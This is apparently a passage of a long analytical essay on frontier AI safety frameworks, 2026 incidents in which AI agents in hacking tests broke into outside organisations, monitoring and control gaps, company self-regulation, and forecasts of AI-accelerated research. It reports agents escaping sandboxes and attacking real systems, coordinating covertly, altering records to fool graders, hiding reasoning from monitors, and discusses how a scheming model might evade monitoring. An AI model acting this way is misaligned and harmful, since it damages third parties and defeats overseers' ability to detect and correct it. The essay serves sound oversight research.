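The academic review *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) used 65 weighted criteria to assess what twelve companies commit to do in the frameworks they published after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. These commitments matter more now because new laws increasingly use the frameworks to hold companies to account, and it is hard to show that a company has broken a vague promise. But a review of this kind can only assess announced safeguards. It can't establish whether a company has put them into practice, or whether it runs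 others, such as a monitor, that its framework doesn't mention.

A company could raise its Guidelight score by publishing a full description of a weak monitor, while one that kept a strong monitor secret would score badly. METR avoids this problem because its staff can examine the systems directly, and in two cases have attacked them. But METR depends on companies giving it access, and only four did so for its first Frontier Risk Report.

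## What did the incidents of 2026 show about safeguards in use?

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems. Both companies had been testing how well the models could hack, and nobody had told the models to attack anyone outside the tests. The best-known victim was Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets.

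A company has a reason to turn off some safeguards in such a test. The public versions of these models run with classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous hacking, which would make a model look less capable than it is. The companies relied instead on sandboxes that should have had no access to the internet.

| Incident | Switched off or absent | What failed | Time before the developer knew | Who found it |
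|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models at Hugging Face, July | Classifiers, chain-of-thought monitoring, automatic review of risky actions | The sandbox | Nine days from the first break-in | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Anthropic models at three organisations, from April | Classifiers and the usual monitoring | The sandbox's settings, which left the internet open | About three months for the earliest | Anthropic, in a review of old tests |
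| An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, January | The same | The same | More than six months | Anthropic, while gathering records for METR |

### Hugging Face

Two OpenAI models were involved, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that the company never meant to release. They were trying to cheat on a hacking test called ExploitGym by finding information about it online. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Most of the trouble came from agents working on those 198.

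In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its deployment safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" in the test. It meant the safeguards for long-running models that it had described publicly that week, after an earlier model misbehaved in internal use. OpenAI therefore already knew that long tasks needed extra monitoring, but did not use it in this test.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published in August, describes a second gap. The company was monitoring chains of thought in many of its main training runs and in most of its internal coding work, but not in these tests. The lack of monitoring is harder to justify than turning off the classifiers, because a monitor that reads the agent's work and alerts a person should hardly affect the score, while a classifier that blocks hacking spoils a test of hacking.

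OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem earlier. In late May an internal team saw agents in training reach the internet without permission and leave messages for one another, although they were supposed to work separately. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced the activity to a test but decided not to stop it, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 5 July responders took an internal service offline after agents had overloaded it, and fixed some weaknesses. The leaders of that response didn't realize that the agents were cooperating, and the tests resumed two days later.

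The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected the attack, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI got in touch the next day as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected its own data. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its own agents, and it connected them to the attack on 20 July, nearly eight weeks after the first sighting in May.

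OpenAI says the chain-of-thought monitors it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but the company tested them on an incident it had already studied closely. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and the alert on 27 June didn't lead anyone to stop the test.

In February, outside critics said that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the "High" level of hacking ability without the safeguards against misalignment that OpenAI's safety framework required (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*). OpenAI answered that the rule applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, which this one had not shown it could do. The models in the July incident had worked independently for days. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, asked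 where the safeguards were now. OpenAI might still argue that a test isn't "deployment", but that would mean its rule left out some of its most dangerous work.

### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, starting on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests that day, and by the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the models ran without "the classifiers and monitoring we usually implement to prevent misuse".

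These models could reach the internet without breaking out of a sandbox. Irregular, an outside company, had built the tests, and a misunderstanding between the two companies left the machines connected to the internet. The instructions told Claude that the machines were not connected. Neither company had checked every route to the internet beforehand or watched the logs in real time.

In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software to a public repository, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. The repository's own security system removed the software after about an hour. Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations by the time it published its account, and neither had noticed anything.

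The first search missed some records of tests with internet access. Anthropic found them in August, along with the January incident. It then searched about 481 million records, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and found no other case as serious. This makes a large undiscovered attack less likely, but that conclusion depends on Claude's ability to recognise one.

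Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe that everything they attacked was simulated. In September, Anthropic wrote that it shouldn't have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed. Further experiments on the first three incidents pointed to recklessness, a willingness to keep working on a task even when this could do harm. They also pointed to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. Mythos 5 was the worst case. When researchers replayed parts of its run with clearer signs that the internet was real, it mostly behaved the same way and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

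In all four incidents, Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence or evade oversight, and no goal beyond the assigned task. It doesn't think it has discovered a new kind of misalignment, but it thinks the known kinds could have more severe consequences than it had believed.

Anthropic's new monitors that can block an action as it happens reliably caught this sort of behaviour, but a new monitor that reads the records afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. Biased reasoning in a chain of thought can evidently mislead a monitor, as it misled Anthropic's staff in July, even when the model is not trying to conceal anything.

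Newer models behave better, but they still need safeguards. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Before doing so, these two newer models always stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the figures may be a poor guide to what they would do on the real internet.

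### What the companies changed

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI temporarily stopped its leading models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research systems. It also shut down the research model responsible for most of the attack. Staff had reported by 23 July that all work with that family of models had ended. On 29 July, however, the company found and shut down another version, which shows that a plan to contain every copy of a model needs an accurate list of the copies.

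In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company used the time to attack and repair its research systems and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold. The company made monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.

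OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. OpenAI wants the system to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If the alert is among the most serious, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Together, these steps could take an hour, in which the 2,000 coding agents in the earlier example would propose about 830 changes.

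The repairs left at least one gap. On 20 September an agent in a training run reached the live internet and used a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. According to Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company admitted that its safety case had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong, even though OpenAI had spent two months strengthening this kind of barrier. No outside company appears to have suffered a break-in this time.

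The pause lasted until 1 October. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that OpenAI had tightened its security and barred internet access during the training of its leading models. OpenAI had previously allowed some training runs limited access.

OpenAI also took time to develop the ability to stop its own models. In August it was still building tools to find and halt tests across the company. In September, TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that a kill switch had failed. The central halting system that OpenAI described in November is therefore recent, and its performance in a real emergency will be better evidence of whether it works than its speed.

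Anthropic paused its hacking tests too, and some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it conceded that it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. It added a classifier that blocks attempts to leave a sandbox, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers must now check that the sandbox is sealed before each test, confirm that the tasks can be solved, tell the model what it may attack, and monitor it in real time. Anthropic also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its leading models, and agreed to let METR investigate all four incidents.

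### Coverage and upkeep

The clearest lesson is that the safeguards did not cover every setting in which agents ran. Both companies monitored many of their internal coding agents, and they tied for the highest grade Guidelight gave that August. But a monitor on coding agents can't catch an agent in a test. Anthropic had spent the spring strengthening its security, at one point moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It later said that this effort had overlooked tests, especially those run by outside partners.

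Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, made his complaint about undeployed safeguards at a briefing in Washington on 29 September. Gioino quotes him as saying that models inside AI companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". Chan thought that running them with "cyber safeguards off" and doing too little red teaming were potentially factors in some of the recent incidents, though he didn't say which incidents. He also suspected that the tests companies publish before a release don't represent how they have actually used the model.

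The companies' own accounts support Chan about the hacking tests. They don't show that internal models generally run without safeguards, and OpenAI's monitoring of most of its coding work is evidence against that. His last point is stronger, because Anthropic admits that its pre-release tests gave no warning of misalignment this severe, and that it had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real.

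The other weakness was in maintaining the safeguards. By spring 2026 Anthropic was creating training tasks faster than its systems could check them for flaws that reward cheating. The company froze changes for about a month in April and found problems in more than 10% of the training environments it was using. In some cases automated monitors had correctly flagged a flawed environment, but human reviewers dismissed the warning. Some training runs had also accidentally rewarded or penalised a model's chain of thought, which could weaken later monitoring.

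The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* predicts that computer security good enough to contain AI robustly will probably take years, while AI capabilities advance much faster. It doesn't show how it reached that estimate. OpenAI's second failure in September fits the prediction, but a company needs only weeks to close many of the gaps described here, such as an unmonitored test or an unchecked internet connection.

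### Would the safeguards have stopped a schemer?

Anthropic's models were reckless, but they did nothing to hide it. In the Hugging Face case, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that some agents altered records of their actions. In the cases METR saw, their stated aim was to fool the automated grader, not people. OpenAI likewise found little sign of attempts to deceive human reviewers. Altered records are a problem even when the agent didn't mean to fool people, because investigators also rely on them.

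Investigators also rely on AI models to read the agents' records, and Chan called the tools they used "super, super unreliable". If people already struggle to reconstruct what happened when the agents wrote openly about their plans, they would probably find it much harder if a model had tried to mislead them.

The good results in hindsight are therefore weak evidence about scheming, because OpenAI's monitors did well on agents that discussed the attack in their chains of thought, and a schemer might not write its plans down so plainly. The failures are more informative, because a test without monitoring would be at least as useful to a schemer as to a reckless model. OpenAI's agents also drew attention to themselves by overloading an internal service and attacking a company that noticed, both of which a competent schemer would try to avoid.

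## Why does practice trail research?

OpenAI had been monitoring most of its internal coding work for months when its agents broke into Hugging Face. About five weeks after the break-in, it made monitoring compulsory for training and tests with its most capable models. This change required no new scientific discovery, so something else had delayed it. Companies rarely explain such delays, and most of the evidence about their causes is indirect.

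### Friction for the people building the models

Safeguards on internal agents slow down the researchers and engineers developing the next model. CSET describes a trade-off between how much security a safeguard adds, how much it hinders the agent's work and how much skilled human attention it uses.

OpenAI faced this trade-off with the long-running model that it withdrew from internal use in 2026. The model had recently disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry, so withdrawing it deprived researchers of a valuable tool. When OpenAI restored limited access, it added a monitor that could pause a session and ask the user to review it. The first version was deliberately cautious, and the company kept adjusting it to reduce unnecessary interruptions without weakening it. When OpenAI reran some of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards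 caught much more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor.

Safeguards spread more easily when they save people trouble. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, now has an "auto mode" in which a model decides whether to permit each action, so the user doesn't have to approve every command. *ControlConf 2026* counts this as a sign that companies are adopting control, but many users probably choose it for convenience. Most control safeguards don't offer that convenience, and if a monitor never finds anything, the people whose work it checks notice only the delay.

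### Computing power and engineering

OpenAI's new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it runs on. If the company's chips are already fully in use, it has to cut the monitored work by about a sixth to make room (1 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 0.83). That is a serious reduction, but OpenAI accepted it within weeks of the Hugging Face incident.

Monitoring may get cheaper. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes a clear signal inside models when they reward hack, or cheat to get a better score. Goodfire built probes that detect this signal efficiently as the model works. The company has an interest in the result because it sells interpretability tools. Also, a probe that detects cheating won't necessarily detect scheming.

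A detector that takes little compute can still be hard to install. A probe reads a model's internal activity, so engineers have to build it into the systems that run the model. Shah and Farquhar call probes "quite a complex change in production" because they affect many parts of Google's infrastructure. Google's probes were for preventing misuse, but monitors for its own agents need similar work. In July 2026, the safety team was still improving the quality, coverage and efficiency of those monitors.

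Shah and Farquhar credit Google's safety framework with starting work on safeguards well before they were needed. An early start matters because agents may run in coding tools, training systems and tests that belong to different teams, each with its own deadlines. OpenAI's two-week pause in August suggests the work can go much faster when a company puts other things aside. But OpenAI was extending a system it already had, which is easier than building a new one.

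### Who checks the flags?

Suppose a company's agents take 1 million actions a day and its monitors flag 1% of them. If a person needs five minutes to check each of the 10,000 flags, the company needs 833 hours of review a day, or about 104 people working eight hours each. Because the agents also run at weekends, it would need about 146 reviewers working five days a week.

If agent activity grows eightfold, the company needs about 833 people a day unless false alarms fall. To manage with the original 104, it would have to cut the share of actions it flags from 1% to 0.125%, ideally without missing more harmful ones.

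The reviewers also have to be skilled. The people best able to recognise sabotage in a training system are often the engineers who would otherwise be improving it, and even they may need more than five minutes to spot it.

The work would also be monotonous. Suppose 10 of the million daily actions are harmful and the monitors flag 9 of them. A reviewer who checks 96 flags a day would see a real case about once every 12 working days, after more than 1,100 false alarms, and would find it hard to stay alert. Human reviewers at Anthropic dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training environments in 2026, even though more than 10% of the environments in use had problems.

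Companies can have AI models discard most of the flags before a person sees them, as OpenAI's layered system is designed to do. This saves labour, but the models may discard a correct flag. Anthropic has published how often its monitors flag simulated attacks, but that rate doesn't show how many of those flags would reach a person.

A company can also send the flag to the user who started the task, as OpenAI did with its long-running model. It then needs fewer specialist reviewers, and the user probably understands the task better than a reviewer would. But the user also wants the task finished, and so has a reason to dismiss the flag.

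### A danger that seems to lie ahead

In spring 2026, a manager could reasonably have doubted whether to pay for control safeguards. Most keynote speakers at that year's ControlConf thought the greatest risk was still to come, and OpenAI's monitors had found various kinds of misbehaviour in its coding agents but no scheming.

Safeguards take time to build, so a company has to start before it needs them, but that doesn't settle which ones to build. *ControlConf 2026* warns that work on today's misbehaviour doesn't transfer cleanly to future conditions, such as when nobody can rely on reading a model's chain of thought. A company could spend heavily on monitors for careless agents and still be unprepared for one that schemes.

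Safety frameworks name thresholds in advance to settle when companies should act, but companies have found it hard to tell when a model has crossed one. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed its threshold for automating AI research, so its 2025 promise on misalignment risks didn't yet apply (Anthropic, 2026). It admitted that it was becoming harder to be confident that a model was below the threshold, and that the decision took more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, because it had promised one for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. That was cautious, but Anthropic was still judging its own model against a threshold it had set.

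### Anthropic's revised policy

Two weeks later, on 24 February, Anthropic replaced the policy that contained the threshold, its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy dated from September 2023 and required stricter safeguards as models became more capable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment.

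The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It requires the company to publish a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks from its models. Outside experts must review the report in some circumstances.

Anthropic (2026) attributed the change partly to the difficulty of measuring danger. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests didn't show that the risk was high either, and by the time longer studies were finished, more powerful models were available. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help it persuade governments and other companies to act, but such ambiguous evidence was unlikely to persuade them. It also found that governments had moved slowly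 and now put more weight on competitiveness and growth.

Anthropic added that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Its example was protection against the most capable state-backed thieves, a standard that the research organisation RAND calls "currently not possible". Anthropic could have made its future requirements easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

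Competition was a large part of the problem. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, by Gallagher, reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME the company couldn't make commitments by itself while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy and later joined Anthropic, described strong pressure to find that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because the opposite finding could have forced a costly slowdown. A rule that penalises a company for finding danger gives it a reason not to look very hard, although Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions.

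Critics saw Anthropic as breaking a promise. The essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* points out that the company had abandoned a commitment not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Anthropic replies, in effect, that pausing alone wouldn't make the world safer if less careful companies carried on. This may be true, but it also allows every company to put off pausing until the others do.

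Anthropic's reasons apply less well to control than to some other safeguards. A company probably needs help to protect its models from the best-equipped governments, but it can monitor its own agents without cooperation from competitors. Competition makes monitoring a bigger sacrifice, because the company could use the computing power and staff to build better models, but monitoring remains possible.

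There is also evidence that a company's own rules can work. Anthropic says its old policy led it to build better classifiers for blocking help with chemical and biological weapons, and that it met the policy's demanding standard at reasonable cost. The new roadmap includes a control safeguard among its goals. Anthropic wants to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and have AI search them for worrying behaviour by people or models. Missing this goal would not break any rule, though Anthropic has promised to grade its progress publicly.

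Anthropic has since strengthened some parts of the policy. Version 3.1 stated more clearly that the company could pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Version 3.2 let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can appoint company directors, request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by 8 July, so outsiders who want to hold the company to it have to keep checking what it requires.

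Companies can still slow down without a binding promise. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that Anthropic saw no need to follow OpenAI in pausing training. By late November, however, Anthropic had delayed the initial training of a new model to improve security. These voluntary delays don't show what Anthropic would do if it didn't want to pause, which is when a promise to pause matters most.

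### Companies judging themselves

In July 2026, Axios reported that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed commitments to pause at specified danger levels. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". The institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk, and several of the reviewers share its concerns, so that description is a critic's judgement. But Anthropic, at least, openly acknowledges changing its commitments.

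A company can also keep a rule and decide that it doesn't apply. In August 2025, xAI said it wouldn't deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, it released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time. According to Gallagher, xAI argued that the limit didn't apply because the model was meant for coding. This reasoning works poorly for control, because coding agents are the ones most likely to have access to important systems.

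OpenAI's defence of GPT-5.3-Codex had a similar problem. It depended on how long the model could work independently, which the company said it had no robust way to measure. Gallagher points out that no independent body could settle the argument before the model's release.

New laws have so far done little to change this. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and New York's RAISE Act will do the same, but both leave most of the content to the companies. Anthropic published a separate document to comply with the California law. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the company's voluntary policy, with no binding safeguards attached to its risk levels. The California law's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Anthropic's annual revenue was approaching $20 billion when Gallagher wrote the article, so the company took in $1 million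 in less than half an hour.

Letting companies write the rules made some sense, because they understood their systems best and the technology was changing quickly. The policy writer Dean Ball has argued that SB 53's lack of detailed requirements is a strength for this reason. A detailed law written in 2024 might well have focused on chatbots and missed agents that work inside AI companies. But a law can let companies choose their techniques and still require someone else to check whether those techniques work.

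Outsiders can usually check only what a company agrees to show them. METR's investigation of the agents behind the Hugging Face attack was meant to involve two days at OpenAI, but the company invited METR back twice because the data METR had seen were too limited. OpenAI deserves credit for the extra access, but METR couldn't have required it.

### What companies keep private

Practice may trail research by less than it appears from published work. Shah and Farquhar say that most of their Google DeepMind team's work on safeguards against severe risks is unpublished, so an outsider comparing research papers with company announcements would underestimate what the company has done.

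Companies can have good reasons for withholding details about their safeguards. Anthropic lists legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and privacy as possible grounds for removing material from its risk reports. When it described its planned security measures in 2024, it left out details that could help an attacker. In AI control, the attacker might be a model. Developers train models on large amounts of public text, so a detailed account of a company's monitoring could end up in the training data of the models being monitored.

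A company can use the same reasons for secrecy to hide a weak safeguard, and outsiders can't easily tell when it does. It could often publish how much of its agents' activity it monitors while keeping the details secret. Secrecy also slows progress at other companies, which may repeat work or mistakes they never hear about.

### Is willingness scarcer than technique?

*ControlConf 2026* reports a hypothesis from the conference's opening talk that safety is limited mainly by how much capability companies are willing to give up for it, rather than by a shortage of techniques. If this is right, we should expect workable safeguards to go unused until something makes companies more willing to give up capability, and then to spread quickly.

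OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident fits this explanation, because the company already knew how to monitor agents and greatly extended the monitoring once the danger was impossible to ignore. Some employees at AI companies also doubt their employers' willingness to act. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates. Researchers and other employees feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

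The companies disagree. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might hold back "even when it costs us". Both have already accepted some delays. These are better evidence than the statements, but they aren't evidence that either company would accept much longer delays.

Companies' unwillingness to act only partly explains the gap. OpenAI spent the summer strengthening its barriers, at considerable cost, and in September an agent still reached the live internet. Mills also reports that researchers have found no technical way to control the most advanced models. Unnamed insiders said that some of these models had hidden their reasoning or given monitors a misleading version of it. The companies haven't published enough about these models for outsiders to judge how common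 this is.

More computing power or better management may not solve the monitoring problem. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two imperfect signs that a model is getting harder to monitor: how well it can solve problems without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can control what it writes in its chain of thought. Models that predict text better, and those with certain new designs, can do more without writing out their reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can give a model more control over its chain of thought. OpenAI concluded that as models become more intelligent, they will become harder to monitor through their chain of thought.

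Companies can choose to avoid some of these changes. In September, Marcus (2026) objected in *Red Alert* to the technique reportedly behind Astra because it could make monitoring much harder. A company could reject a design like that and accept a less capable model. Avoiding the effect of better text prediction is much harder, because better prediction is a large part of what makes a new model better.

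The hypothesis therefore needs to specify how much a company would have to give up for safety. A company willing to give up any amount of capability could always be safe by not building the model, so technique would never be the constraint. For the models of early 2026, safeguards meant giving up around 20% in computing power, and willingness was probably scarcer than technique, because companies had useful monitors and didn't apply them everywhere. For the strongest unreleased models, relying on today's techniques may mean not using the model at all. Some of the insiders Mills interviewed think better techniques can solve this problem, while others want companies to stop training new models entirely.

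## Could an intelligence explosion arrive before safeguards are hardened?

AI companies increasingly use AI to build AI, so their next models may come faster than their last. If the acceleration is sharp enough, a company could still be repairing its safeguards for one model when its staff start using a much more capable one. The argument that this will happen has four premises:

- AI may soon speed up AI research sharply.
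- A company has to harden its safeguards against the models it is using at the time.
- Hardening includes steps that take weeks or months, however much computing power the company has.
- Companies won't wait for the hardening to finish.

Different people hold different parts of this argument. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, defend the claim about speed and add that guardrails that were adequate at first "could quickly become insufficient". Speakers at ControlConf worried that today's safeguards won't suit later models. The Center for AI Safety makes a strong version of the claim about calendar time, predicting that secure containment will take years. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect very fast progress and don't think companies are on track to be ready for it.

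The conclusion needs all four premises. If each had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the conclusion would have a chance of 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The real figure would probably be higher, because fast progress also leaves less time for hardening and increases the disadvantages of waiting.

### How AI could speed up its own development

AI improves when developers use more computing power or better software, which includes algorithms, training methods and data. More computing power usually requires more chips, which take a long time to design and manufacture, but better software can run on chips developers already have. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by the research organisation Forethought, describes a "software feedback loop" in which AI improves the software behind AI.

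Eth and Davidson asked what would happen if AI could do all the work of a company's research staff while the number of chips stayed the same. The company could soon run many more AI researchers than it has human researchers. Some of the AI researchers' discoveries would let the same chips run more of them, or better ones, which would make further discoveries. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work.

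Which effect is stronger depends on r, the returns to research effort, which is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Suppose r is 1.5 and each gain in efficiency lets the company run proportionally more AI researchers. When total effort doubles, the workforce grows by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, so the next doubling of total effort takes less time. If one doubling takes 12 months, the next two take about 8.5 and 6. If r is 0.7, the workforce grows only 1.6-fold, and the doublings take 12, 15 and 18 months. Progress keeps accelerating if r is above 1 and slows if it is below.

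To estimate r, Eth and Davidson compared how fast software had improved with how fast the number of researchers had grown. For example, between 2012 and 2017, the computing power image recognition programs needed for the same results fell to an eighteenth of what it had been. They concluded that r is probably above 1. If so, the first AI systems able to do all of AI research might produce dramatically better ones within months.

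*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a GovAI paper that Alan Chan presented in Washington in September 2026, brought this argument to a much wider audience. Its co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. The journalist Dong Jing reports in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文* that the paper cites central estimates of r between about 1.2 and 1.9, from three areas of AI research. If AI took over all of the work and returns stayed that high, progress could become ten times faster in about a year and a half, so a year's worth of progress at today's rate would take about five weeks.

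These estimates come from a period when researchers' computing power grew every year. If some of the progress came from running bigger experiments, r would be lower when only the number of researchers grew. Chan and colleagues think one company could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands of people who do such work today. But without more chips, the number of experiments they could run would not grow in proportion.

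Training takes time too. If a new model needs three months of training, the company can't produce a new generation every month, however many ideas it has. Eth and Davidson think both limits would slow progress without necessarily stopping the acceleration, because better algorithms also make experiments and training more efficient. That is plausible, but a company that uses an efficiency gain to finish training in half the time can't use the same gain to train a bigger model.

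The GovAI paper doesn't treat an intelligence explosion as certain. According to Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, the paper acknowledges that limited computing power, work that is hard to automate, diminishing returns or long training runs could prevent many of its scenarios.

### What the evidence from inside companies shows

The best evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic is probably improving its models around twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR wouldn't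 be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably contributed in late 2025.

The estimate depends heavily on how METR analyses a combined score from many benchmarks. Its preferred method gives 1.9 times the earlier rate, while other methods give from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR includes models from other developers, it gets 1.4 times. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

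*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year. Outsiders can't properly check the claim about bottlenecks because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks.

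The result surprised some well-informed people. According to Mowshowitz, Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Greenblatt may have been too cautious, or METR's main figure may be too high. If the overall speed-up were 1.4 times and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, AI's contribution would be a factor of 1.32, just above Greenblatt's range.

Anthropic also reports that in August 2026 AI did 26% of its internal research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. In January, CSET's *When AI Builds AI* described two ways of seeing AI's role in research, either as the beginning of a feedback loop or as a change more like the move from paper to spreadsheets. Anthropic's figures suggest that AI is more than a better set of tools, since a spreadsheet can't do a quarter of the work with so little supervision.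 Still, the 26% is the company's own measure, and the remaining tasks may be the hardest to automate.

### How fast capabilities are growing

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons on METR's mostly software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold in a year. The best public models now reach about 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks. In its January update, METR (2026) still estimated a doubling time of around seven months for 2019 to 2025.

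The growth rate is more reliable than the horizon of any one model. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the estimates of human working time were systematically off. Such an error is a real possibility for long tasks, because in January METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

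This uncertainty has already led one careful forecaster to revise her forecast. In January 2026, METR's Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that her forecast was much too conservative. According to Clark's *Automating AI Research*, she then thought 100 hours by December was a reasonable possibility. The November figure of 27 hours is much closer to her original forecast, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

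Real work looks harder for AI than benchmark tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The extrapolated length of tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. This is the best evidence against a sudden explosion, because AI research is messy real work. It doesn't directly contradict METR's finding about Anthropic, since AI could speed up a company's research by doing many short tasks.

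The gap may come partly from how developers train models. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, but is harder to apply to choosing a research direction. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR therefore included some tasks that require judgement, and models did noticeably worse on several of them.

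### Forecasts that disagree

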